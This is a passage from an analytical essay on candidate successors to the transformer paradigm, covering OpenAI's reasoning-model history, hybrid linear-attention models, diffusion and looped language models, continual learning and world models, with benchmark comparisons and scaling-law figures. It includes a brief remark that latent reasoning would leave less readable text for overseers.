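McGrew explains why reasoning seemed to be what models lacked. Most people can multiply two five-digit numbers with time and paper, but not instantly, and GPT-3 had to answer instantly. Training it on more text would only partly help, because people mostly write down their conclusions and leave out the thinking that led to them. The model had to learn for itself which chains of thought led to correct answers, which RL made possible.

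For years the work produced little. Tworek blames shortcomings in the data, the algorithms and the design of the experiments, and says that the team couldn't get RL to scale. Like many research groups, the team also needed good results to get more compute, but couldn't get good results without it.

Eventually an experiment showed a faint sign that the method might work. Pachocki told Tworek that OpenAI now had some GPUs available and asked him to test whether the result held at larger scale. Tworek says the team then worked three times as hard, and that early successes created momentum. The team increased the scale of RL by several orders of magnitude. The project was known as Q-Star and then Strawberry before OpenAI released it as o1-preview in September 2024.

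Kaiser puts GPT-4o's score on AIME, the school mathematics competition, at about 13%, o1-preview's at 56% and the full o1's at 83%, and says that even 80% had seemed very hard to reach. But these gains were mainly in subjects where a program can check the answer. The description of The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025), another interview with Tworek, calls o1 a "tech demo good at puzzles" and associates o3 with the shift to using tools. McGrew says that while training o1, OpenAI already wanted the model to use tools during its reasoning. Adding that ability took until o3, released in April 2025.

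This history comes from three men who worked at OpenAI and told it after the project had succeeded, so they are likely to remember more foresight than there was. Still, their accounts are compatible, and each describes work on reasoning that began long before o1's release. OpenAI also made long-term bets that didn't lead to a new generation of products. For example, it spent years teaching a robot to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, although McGrew says some ideas from that work later helped with language models. The history of o1 therefore shows that a lab can support an unproven method for years, but not how often such support succeeds.

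### How quickly rivals followed

McGrew says that reasoning spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic in "just a few months". DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024. Google followed with an experimental model in December, and Anthropic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, about five months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

This speed supports the optimistic answer because it suggests that other labs can soon adopt one lab's breakthrough. If a successor to the transformer spread as fast, it would hardly matter which lab found it.

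However, the months between releases measure only how far behind the rivals were, not how long their work took, since some may have started long before September 2024. People who move between labs take ideas with them, often years before there is a product. Anthropic's founders were at OpenAI in 2020, when, according to McGrew, the roadmap was already clear to the people involved. He gives a similar example from computer use, in which a model operates a computer as a person would. Two people worked on this at OpenAI before Anthropic's founders left. One went to Anthropic, which later released such a feature, and the other stayed and developed OpenAI's version, Operator.

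The rivals also already had capable base models to which they could apply RL, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. Kaiser makes a related point about universities, which could rarely afford large-scale pretraining but can research reasoning because they can start from a finished model. A rival copying a new architecture would usually have to pretrain a new base model first, which would probably take longer than five months.

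### What kind of jump it was

A jump, as defined here, requires a lab to move its main investment to a method that has matched or beaten its best system. OpenAI's shift to reasoning models met this definition only gradually. The first release was far better at mathematics than earlier models but was not yet a general replacement for them. OpenAI invested heavily only later, as post-training compute caught up with pretraining compute.

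OpenAI started adding RL while pretraining still worked. McGrew said in 2025 that pretraining was working "really well", with only the diminishing returns that scaling laws predict. But progress was slow because a large pretraining run occupies a whole data centre for months, and the next one needs a bigger data centre, which takes years to build. Improvements in reasoning took about six months. A lab therefore has good reason to add RL even if it expects pretraining to keep improving models indefinitely. Pretraining loss at OpenAI later fell, which confirms that the method still had room to improve.

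This counts against Alexander's prediction that frontier labs won't risk new paradigms while scaling still works, since OpenAI spent years working on reasoning during such a period. His claim may still be right about replacements, which are riskier. When RL was a small part of the budget, OpenAI could have abandoned it with little loss and still had GPT-4o. A lab that uses a full pretraining run on a new architecture loses months of data centre time if the model disappoints.

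The history also counts against his view that labs could adopt a new method within months because they already have the scale. Reasoning took about five and a half years to get from Sutskever's plan to o1-preview. The need for scale explains some of that delay, since Kaiser says reasoning models have to start from a strong pretrained model, such as GPT-4. But Tworek's team also spent years working out which data, algorithms and experiments would make RL work, and more chips wouldn't have solved all of those problems. A new architecture could need a similar period of trial and error, although coding agents may now shorten it.

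The case therefore supports the claim that labs can evolve the paradigm early, but it provides little evidence that they can replace the transformer early, because none of them tried to. According to McGrew, even a modest change of architecture requires the lab to "start back from the beginning", pretrain a model with the new design and then repeat the whole process of training it to reason. The more RL improves the existing model, the more of this work a new design needs before anyone can compare the two fairly.

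McGrew and Tworek disagree about whether such a replacement is necessary. McGrew thinks the field already has the fundamental ideas, which are transformers, scaled-up pretraining and reasoning, and that people looking back from 2035 will see nothing new of that importance. Tworek now thinks the transformer is the bottleneck to faster progress. He once expected scaling RL to lead directly to human-level AI, but changed his mind when it proved less powerful than he had thought.

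Labs might also reach a new paradigm gradually. Kaiser expects the boundary between pretraining and RL to become "more of a slider", with labs starting RL from weaker base models and leaving more of the learning to it. If labs went far enough in this direction, they would arrive at the RL-based pretraining that Genewein and colleagues list as a possible paradigm shift, and they could compare each new model with the last one along the way. For now, they can't go very far, because RL needs answers that a program can check, and most of what a model learns in pretraining, such as how to tell a joke that suits its audience, has no such answer.

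## Candidate successors that change the architecture

The transformer's design limits how efficiently it can use compute. The computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length. The model also writes one token at a time, so a long answer takes thousands of sequential passes through the network. Every token goes through the same number of layers, whether it completes a common phrase or a difficult step in a proof. Researchers have tried to remove these limits with fixed-size memories that the model updates as it reads, diffusion models that fill in many tokens at once, and networks that repeat some of their layers.

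How much any of these designs would help depends on how it changes the scaling law. If a new design raised the exponent α from 0.05 to 0.06, halving the reducible loss would take about 100,000 times the compute instead of a million. Most improvements don't change α but shift the curve by a constant, so that a model needs, say, half the compute to reach any given loss. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, halving the requirement is equivalent to less than four months of growth, and a lab gets that benefit only once. A design might also leave the curve unchanged and make the finished model cheaper to run.

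### A running memory of fixed size

In a text of 1,000 tokens, comparing every token with every other takes a million comparisons in each attention layer. A text 100 times longer takes ten billion, or 10,000 times as many. A layer with a fixed-size memory instead updates that memory once per token, so it makes 1,000 updates for the short text and 100,000 for the long one, only 100 times as many. (A single update costs about as much as comparing a token with one or two hundred others, so the saving appears only in longer texts. The rest of a transformer's work grows in proportion to length.)

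The keys and values that attention stores also take up a lot of memory. Dubach puts them at roughly 320 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model and a text of a million tokens. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares single layers at 32,000 tokens. A memory-saving form of attention needs 128 megabytes, while a fixed-memory layer needs about one megabyte, whatever the text's length.

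Linear attention, the simplest such layer, never removes anything from its memory S, so old associations between keys and values interfere with new ones. State-space models such as Mamba-2 shrink the whole memory slightly at each step, which lets old material fade. Gated DeltaNet, a layer that several recent models use, also corrects individual entries:

Sₜ = gₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − bₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + bₜ vₜkₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜqₜ

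As before, q, k and v are the token's query, key and value. I is the identity matrix, and each key has length one. The layer computes g and b, both between 0 and 1, from the current token. The part in brackets erases a share b of whatever the memory now returns for this key, and the last term writes the same share of the new value. The factor g controls how fast everything else fades. If both are 1, the new value completely replaces the old one and the rest of the memory stays as it was. A text might say that a meeting is on Monday and later that it has moved to Friday, and a trained layer could overwrite the day without losing the venue. (The correction is one step of gradient descent on the error in recalling v from k. Methods that update a model's weights during use take this idea much further.)

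A fixed-size memory can't recall everything exactly. If keys are 128 numbers long, at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another. Once the memory holds more associations than that, retrieving one value also brings back traces of others.

Merrill and colleagues measured the effect by training small models on short pieces of code. In one test, a model had to look up a single entry in a long list of bits. The transformer and a hybrid of a transformer and a recurrent model were nearly perfect, while the purely recurrent model got 83% right with 64 entries and 68% with 128, when guessing would give 50%. In another test, a model had to follow a long series of changes to some variables. The recurrent model was nearly perfect, but the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the series grew. Only the hybrid could do a task that combined lookup and tracking changes.

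### Why hybrids keep some attention

Hybrids keep full attention in a few layers so they can still look up exact details. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Moonshot AI tested different ratios of fixed-memory layers to full-attention layers. Their fixed-memory layer, Kimi Delta Attention, gives each dimension of the memory its own rate of forgetting. On held-out text, a model with only full attention had a perplexity of 5.77 (lower is better). Three fixed-memory layers for every attention layer gave the best result, 5.65, while fifteen for every attention layer gave 5.82, worse than full attention alone.

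There is also a theoretical reason to keep some full-attention layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies a task made up of several lookups, each depending on the one before. On this task, even exponentially many extra linear-attention layers barely make up for the missing full-attention layers.

Developers have chosen different ratios of linear layers to attention layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three linear layers for each attention layer, and that the largest version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H has 54 Mamba-2 layers and 10 attention layers. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) reports a ratio of seven to one for the larger of its two Ring-linear models.

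Hybrids reduce the computation that attention requires, but it still grows with the square of the text's length. If a quarter of the layers use full attention, a model makes a quarter as many comparisons as a standard transformer, but a text 100 times longer still requires 10,000 times as many.

### The matched hybrid comparisons

Moonshot AI and the Allen Institute for AI have each trained a hybrid and a transformer with similar recipes. In each pair of scores below, the transformer's score comes first.

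| | Kimi Linear | Olmo Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Moonshot AI | Allen Institute for AI |
| Parameters | 48 billion, 3 billion active per token | 7 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | Almost 6 trillion |
| Training operations (6ND) | 2.5 × 10^22 | About 2.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 47.2 / 51.0 | 31.2 / 35.7 |
| Mathematics | 54.7 / 54.7 | 23.3 / 27.0 |
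| Code | 59.5 / 60.2 | 19.6 / 17.1 |
| RULER, retrieval from long text | 81.3 / 84.3 | 70.9 / 76.9 |

(The two columns use different tests of mathematics and code. Olmo's RULER scores come from a later stage of training.)

Olmo Hybrid is the larger of the two experiments by training compute. It reached the same loss on web text as the earlier Olmo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. It trailed on code at first but caught up after further training on selected data. This is strong evidence that a hybrid can learn more from each token. The result on long texts is harder to interpret, because three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. The hybrid replaced those layers and kept the ones with full attention, so part of its advantage may come from replacing layers that were poorly suited to long texts.

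Neither comparison shows a better exponent. Using five smaller model sizes, Zhang and colleagues fitted a loss of 2.3092·C^(−0.0536) for the transformer and 2.2879·C^(−0.0527) for the hybrid, with C in petaflop/s-days. The hybrid was about 1.16 times as efficient in the range they tested, equivalent to about three weeks of growth if effective compute increases tenfold a year, but its exponent was slightly worse. If extrapolated, the curves would cross near 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2,000 times the largest run in the fit, though the difference between the exponents is so small that it could easily be noise. Moonshot may also have understated the hybrid's efficiency, because it tuned the training settings for the transformer and reused them for the hybrid.

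Merrill and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters and found that the scaling exponents for the hybrid and the transformer were statistically indistinguishable. The coefficient on training data was lower for the hybrid, at 83.7 compared with 94.9 for the transformer. They project that a hybrid needs 1.3 times fewer tokens at a billion parameters and 1.9 times fewer at 70 billion. The larger figure is an extrapolation from imprecise fits. At 10^22 operations, the uncertainty range for the projected difference in loss includes zero.

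They also have a theory for why the advantage should be a constant factor. Predicting text involves many small tasks, and a hybrid can represent some that a transformer can't, so it can learn more from the same tokens. In their theory, this lowers the scaling curve's coefficient and leaves the exponent unchanged. *Every Attention Matters* also fitted a better scaling curve for its hybrids than for full attention, so the advantage doesn't depend on one developer's recipe.

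The savings in running cost are larger but depend on text length. At a million tokens, Kimi Linear needs up to 75% less memory for keys and values and generates text up to six times as fast. Much of that speed comes from using the freed memory to serve more requests at once. On a single request, it is only about twice as fast, and at 4,000 tokens the two designs run at similar speeds. Hybrids therefore suit agents and reasoning models, which write at length.

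### A hybrid near the frontier

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. SGLang's guide to running the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that in the first independent test, K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of several benchmarks, while the leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Better models have come out since, but K3 showed that a hybrid can be trained at frontier scale.

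Kimi K3's success doesn't show how much its architecture helped. Moonshot claims 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, but *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, credits the gain in training efficiency to changes throughout the model and its training software. Moonshot also hasn't disclosed how many tokens or GPU-hours it used. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that K3 is far behind frontier models in cybersecurity and mathematics. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 partly on the answers of stronger models, which would raise its benchmark scores for reasons unrelated to its architecture. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka sees most of the new components as replacements that make the model cheaper to run.

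A lab might be able to convert a finished transformer into a hybrid instead of pretraining one from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) studies how to do this by keeping attention in some layers, replacing it in the others and then training the model to recover what it has lost. Choosing the layers is difficult because a 32-layer model that keeps attention in 8 layers has more than ten million possible arrangements. If conversion works for the largest models, a lab could adopt a hybrid design without giving up its best existing model. Conversion would be much less useful if the new paradigm changed what the model learns to predict.

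### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model generates text by filling in blanks. In the common masked version, the training program hides a random share of a text's tokens (from almost none to all of them) and adjusts the model to predict them from the remaining tokens on either side. To write an answer, the model starts from a row of blanks, predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, and repeats the process for the rest. An answer of 1,000 tokens might take 100 passes, while an ordinary model, which generates one token at a time, would need 1,000.

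A diffusion language model usually still uses a transformer, but one that attends to text in both directions. It replaces next-token prediction as the pretraining task, so it counts as a paradigm shift under the definition used here, even though it can keep almost all of the transformer's layers.

Filling in several blanks at once is fast but can produce errors, because the model chooses each token independently of the others. If a sentence could end equally well in "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that fills both blanks together may write "Los York". Using more rounds avoids such mistakes but is slower. As a compromise, most large diffusion models now write short blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block, which also lets them write texts of any length and reuse stored computations from earlier blocks.

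The first well-known large diffusion language model, LLaDA, has 8 billion parameters. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes it as competitive with Meta's Llama 3. Dubach says it also beats GPT-4o on tasks that require recalling text in reverse order, which are hard for ordinary models because they are trained only to predict forwards. But different teams trained LLaDA and Llama on different data, so the comparison is a poor test of the method. Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion reached 1,479 tokens a second. The developers of some commercial diffusion models, including Inception Labs' Mercury, report speeds up to ten times those of ordinary models.

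Wang, He and colleagues (2026) at Cornell and Amazon ran a much fairer comparison in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. They trained about 1,700 models with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters on the same data, and measured how much more training compute a diffusion model needs to match an ordinary transformer's loss. An earlier study had estimated 16 times as much. The results below are for a compute budget of 10^20 operations.

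| Diffusion model | Training compute relative to a transformer |
| --- | --- |
| Whole text at once, older way of scoring | 17.8× |
| Whole text at once, exact scoring | 12.8× |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 7.8× |
| Blocks of 16 tokens | 6.3× |
| Blocks of 8 tokens | 4.6× |
| Blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0× |

The older score averages over random orders of filling in the blanks, which the model would never use in practice. Exact scoring follows the order the model would use. The versions that work in blocks also use one part of the network to process the finished text and another to fill in the blanks. Training them this way takes less compute than putting both the finished text and the blanks through one large network.

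Even with blocks of four tokens, then, diffusion needs more training compute to reach the same performance, by a factor that tenfold yearly growth would take nearly six months to cover. A block of four also limits the model to four tokens per pass, so the version that needs the least training compute has the least speed to gain. The exact score assumes that the model reveals one token at a time, so it leaves out any quality the model loses by revealing several at once.

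The fitted exponents are slightly better for diffusion, 0.0659 for the whole-text version against 0.0618 for the transformer. But if both trends continued, diffusion wouldn't overtake the transformer until about 10^37 operations. The earliest crossing among all the fitted variants would be near 10^30, still a thousand times the size of a 10^27-operation run. Extrapolating that far isn't reliable evidence for or against diffusion, especially since these fits have no term for irreducible loss. In Wang and colleagues' largest check, at 3 × 10^20 operations, the gap persisted, but that budget is only about an eight-hundredth of Olmo Hybrid's.

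*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that diffusion models match ordinary ones at scale and might overtake them at very large scale because their fitted irreducible loss is lower. Irreducible loss is the least certain number in any scaling law, and in principle it should depend on the text, not the model, so a small difference in it is weak evidence. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) says the scaling of these models is far less understood than that of ordinary language models and leaves open whether they follow comparable laws.

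The clearer benefit is speed. When a chip generates one token at a time for a few users, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. A diffusion model works on a whole block of tokens at once, so the chip does more calculation per fetch. According to Wang and colleagues, open-weight diffusion models have a reported output about 2.5 times that of ordinary models at similar accuracy. A lab that generates a lot of text for RL and for customers might accept a more expensive pretraining run to get this speed. That would lower the cost of using the model, but returns to pretraining could still flatten.

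### Reasoning inside the network

A chain of thought gives a transformer more computation for each answer, but each token it writes carries at most 17 bits of information if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, while the network's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps in that internal state. Researchers at Meta proposed one such method, Coconut, in 2024. The model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input without turning it into a word. Such a model would leave less readable text for overseers to check.

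Pathway, a start-up, is building models around this idea. In *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says that writing a chain of thought is not the best way to reason and amounts to gluing reasoning on top of a transformer. The company promotes the results of a 150-million-parameter model on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Success on puzzles at that size is weak evidence that the design would make a better general language model.

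Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, are easier to compare with ordinary transformers. A few opening layers process the token, a block of layers then runs several times, and a few closing layers predict the next token. With two opening layers, a block of four layers that runs four times, and two closing layers, the token passes through 20 layers, but the model stores weights for only eight.

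Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, a study from the Technical University of Munich, measured what the repetition is worth. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight passes through the block, keeping the total amount of processing per token equal, and fitted

L = E + A·(N_once + r^φ·N_rec)^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that a token passes through once, and N_rec is the number in the repeated block, which runs r times. D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much repetition helps. If φ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the extra passes would be useless.

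The fitted exponent was 0.46, so running one block four times helps about as much as having 1.9 different blocks, but takes as much compute as having four. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion.

For their largest comparison, Schwethelm and colleagues used about 4 × 10^20 operations and 47 billion tokens. From the dimensions they give, the ordinary model had about 1.1 billion parameters and the looped one about 460 million. The looped model's loss was 0.061 higher, within the 0.05 to 0.08 range they had measured in much smaller models with four passes. So looping made the model worse for its training compute, and the gap showed no sign of closing at larger scale. A better way of connecting the passes raised φ to 0.65, so part of the penalty comes from the design, but even a φ of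 1 would only bring looped models level with ordinary ones.

Larger looped models have produced impressive results but have not overturned this finding. Huginn and Ouro, which have up to about 3 billion parameters, often match much larger transformers, but every pass adds to the compute needed for training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the Ouro report, compared looped models with standard ones that had a separate set of layers for each pass. The standard models did better, by a margin that grew with the number of passes and shrank as models got larger.

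Loss may understate the benefits of looping. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier comparisons at equal compute in which looped models recalled fewer facts but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning tests. If that held at larger scale, looping might be most useful to a lab that cares more about reasoning than stored knowledge. It could also lower running costs if extra passes replaced long written chains of thought. For that to work, models would have to improve reliably with more passes, but *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling of current looped models as unreliable.

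## Candidate successors that change how models learn

Looped and diffusion models still learn the way today's transformers do, and some researchers think this way of learning will limit models more than their architecture will. They object that models need far more examples than people do and stop learning when training ends. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Tworek left OpenAI to work on the problem. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he complains that a model has no good way to update its knowledge after it fails.

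Models learn from far more examples than people do. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence, while the Allen Institute trained Olmo Hybrid, a small model by current standards, on almost 6 trillion tokens. But such comparisons somewhat understate how much experience people draw on. A teenager who learns to drive in 50 hours has already spent 15 years or so seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. Models can also learn quickly within a conversation, often picking up an invented format from two or three examples, but they don't retain it after the conversation ends.

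### Catastrophic forgetting

A model with two weights can show why lasting learning is difficult. Suppose its answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at zero.

| Training | Weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
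| A, then B | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| A, then B with w₁ frozen | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| A and B together | (3, −1) | 2 | 3 |

Training on B changes only w₁, because the second input is zero and w₂ has no effect on the error. The model then fits B but no longer fits A. The last row shows that the model can fit both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't move w₂ to the value that would preserve A. Freezing w₁ protects A but makes B impossible to learn. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* calls this trade-off the stability–plasticity dilemma, a term that goes back to Stephen Grossberg's work in the 1980s.

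Large networks have the same problem with billions of shared weights. Mixing old examples with the new ones helps, as in the last row, but retraining on a large part of the original data takes a lot of compute. Making networks larger doesn't seem to help, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites a study that found worse forgetting in larger language models. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky say in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2026) that researchers have lacked a theory of when and why continual learning fails, and they propose one for deep, wide networks.

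Reinforcement learning (RL) may cause less forgetting than other kinds of training. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts, as they do in RL, than from material produced elsewhere. A likely reason is that RL changes how often the model produces behaviours it already has, so the model stays closer to what it was.

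### Notes outside the weights

The simplest remedy doesn't change the model's weights. After each task, software stores a transcript or notes on what happened. When a new task arrives, the software finds the relevant records and puts them in the model's context, where the model can use them like any other text.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps in six fields, including programming and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and prices in a mix of cents and dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent remembers becomes wrong.

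The researchers ran each system both with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context performed best, with a gain of 25.4%. At that rate, an agent that scored 40 out of 100 without experience would score about 55 with it. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained only 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents also tended to stick to early mistaken conclusions after feedback had contradicted them.

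*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested newer models on 120 professional jobs, each consisting of five assignments that build on one another. In one job, an agent maintains an old processor design. It lists the later bug fixes that matter, then has to reuse that list when it tests the processor, adapts the fixes and writes to customers. The best system, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 86% of the first assignments but completed all five in only 23% of the jobs, even with feedback and one chance to revise each failed submission.

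These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they appear. Assignments have 27 requirements on average, and an agent must meet all of them to pass. If it had an independent 98% chance of meeting each one, it would pass only 58% of assignments. A failure also ends the job, so later assignments count as failed even though the agent never attempted them. The exam's designers acknowledge that measuring how much an agent benefits from knowledge carried between jobs would require a second run with its memory reset each time.

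Notes would be much easier to move to a new paradigm than knowledge stored in a model's weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that lessons stored by one model also helped other models. If a lab replaced its transformer with something else, its customers might be able to keep the experience their agents had accumulated, provided the successor could read text.

### Updating weights during use

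Test-time training treats the text a model is reading as training data. The model predicts each next token, measures its error and adjusts some of its weights before reading on. A fact from page 1 can then affect its answer on page 300 through the changed weights, even if attention no longer reaches page 1.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) also trains the initial weights to be a good starting point for these updates. In 3-billion-parameter models trained on 164 billion tokens, the method benefited from longer texts in the same way as full attention, while Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet did not. It was 2.7 times as fast as full attention on a 128,000-token text.

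*Titans* (2025), from Google, keeps the main network fixed during use and adds a small memory network that continues to learn. The memory corrects its errors of recall much as Gated DeltaNet does, but it can have several layers, and it carries some of each correction forward:

Uₜ = h·Uₜ₋₁ − r·∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − a)·Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

M is the memory's weights, and ℓ is its error in recalling the current token. The gradient ∇ℓ is large when a token is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory most. The factor h sets how much of the previous update carries over, r sets the size of the correction, and a sets how quickly old material fades. If a report on a routine inspection suddenly mentions a fire, the mention produces a large update, and because of h, the next few sentences also change the memory more than they otherwise would.

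Google's researchers report that Titans can handle texts of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the model, says the results were difficult to reproduce because Google released no code and left several design choices unclear. Google's later *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea by letting different parts of a network update at different speeds. A fast part might change every few tokens and a slow part only after millions, which could let a model absorb new details without disturbing older knowledge. The experiments used models far smaller than frontier models.

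These methods don't yet provide continual learning as defined here, because what they learn usually doesn't last. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, calls this "test time memorization" because typically nothing carries over once the memory is cleared. A lab could choose not to clear it, but then the memory would have to absorb one unrelated task after another, and forgetting would again be a problem. For now, these designs are better understood as more efficient substitutes for a long context.

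### Retraining on experience

The third method is to periodically retrain the model on its own work. A developer records what an agent did and how it turned out, trains on the useful cases, tests the new version and releases it. To limit the damage from a bad update, the developer can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest frozen. If the result is bad, the developer can remove the added weights. According to *Transformer*, this works for small updates but not for larger changes in skill.

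Companies already sell versions of this. A start-up called Trajectory lets customers connect an open model to their applications and then automatically retrains it on feedback, according to Inc. Russia. Customers use it for tasks such as analysing contracts. The model retains what it learns from use, but it is a specialised copy rather than one general model that keeps learning from everyone.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model studied tool use, then finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions instead of its weights, improved finance scores by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, so keeping knowledge in text doesn't prevent forgetting if the system keeps rewriting the text. Only one method, a form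 of self-distillation, finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects. It trains the model on new material while keeping it close to its previous version.

That protection can also make outdated facts harder to replace. In a second experiment, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Distillation methods struggled, probably because keeping a model close to its previous version preserves its errors along with its knowledge. RL was best at replacing outdated facts, though it was sensitive to errors in the scores.

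*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between keeping experience in context and training on it. The agents, built on a 9-billion-parameter model, worked through 109 tasks in four settings, such as repairing one software library or querying one database. The researchers scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

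| Method | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| No memory of earlier tasks | 28.8% |
| Earlier attempts kept in context | 49.4% |
| Earlier attempts kept in context, plus RL | 51.6% |

Context alone provided most of the improvement, and RL added only 2.2 points. Agents with earlier attempts in context often skipped inspecting or checking the current task, apparently because they treated it like the previous ones. RL partly corrected this. The experiment used at most 44 tasks in any setting, which favours context because there is little to store. It didn't test whether RL damaged the model's other skills.

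### Douglas's forecast

A convincing solution would have to show that, after months of work, a system does better on new tasks than a fresh copy of itself, without losing its other abilities or relying on outdated facts. Its running costs also shouldn't keep rising as it gains experience. No experiment described here tests all of this at once, though self-distillation comes closest to meeting the retention requirement, and context has produced the largest measured improvement.

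Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was less difficult than it seemed.

The models released by early December 2026 don't support this. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released flagship models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with a knowledge cutoff of June, which is consistent with a model that its developer trains and then freezes. None of the three companies has announced a general model whose weights keep changing as customers use it. In October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still described agents as unable to improve reliably over long deployments, and warned that developers lack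 a dependable way to undo errors introduced by continual fine-tuning.

Douglas could reply that "satisfying" doesn't require changing weights. Lambert expects further scaling to produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong essay, makes the case for gradual improvement. It reports that Kimi K2.5 brings up stored notes when they are irrelevant, while Claude ignores them, and it predicts that better memory and longer contexts will make this sort of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

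The experiments partly support this reply, since models do improve when their history is in context. But an agent that read and wrote 50,000 tokens a day would fill Fable 5.2's million-token context in 20 days and then have to decide what to discard. On public evidence, labs have a useful partial substitute for continual learning, and Douglas's forecast looks likely to fail unless that substitute counts as a solution.

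A lab might also have a better method but hesitate to release it because a model that keeps changing is hard to test. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, adds that many alignment methods assume a single fixed model.

### World models

Continual learning can be added to a pretrained transformer, so it would extend the current paradigm. LeCun wants a larger change, based on world models. In O'Brien (2026), *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, he describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who founded a company in this field, divides world models into renderers, which produce convincing images, simulators, which must represent physical structure faithfully, and planners, which work out what a robot should do. LeCun is mainly interested in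 planning.

He doesn't think such a model should predict every pixel. In a video of a car passing a tree, the car's path is predictable and the movement of each leaf is not, so a model that has to reproduce the whole image spends much of its capacity on details that don't matter. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions in an abstract representation. During training, the program hides part of a video. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible part x into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor P, uses that list to predict the representation of the hidden part y:

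loss = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖

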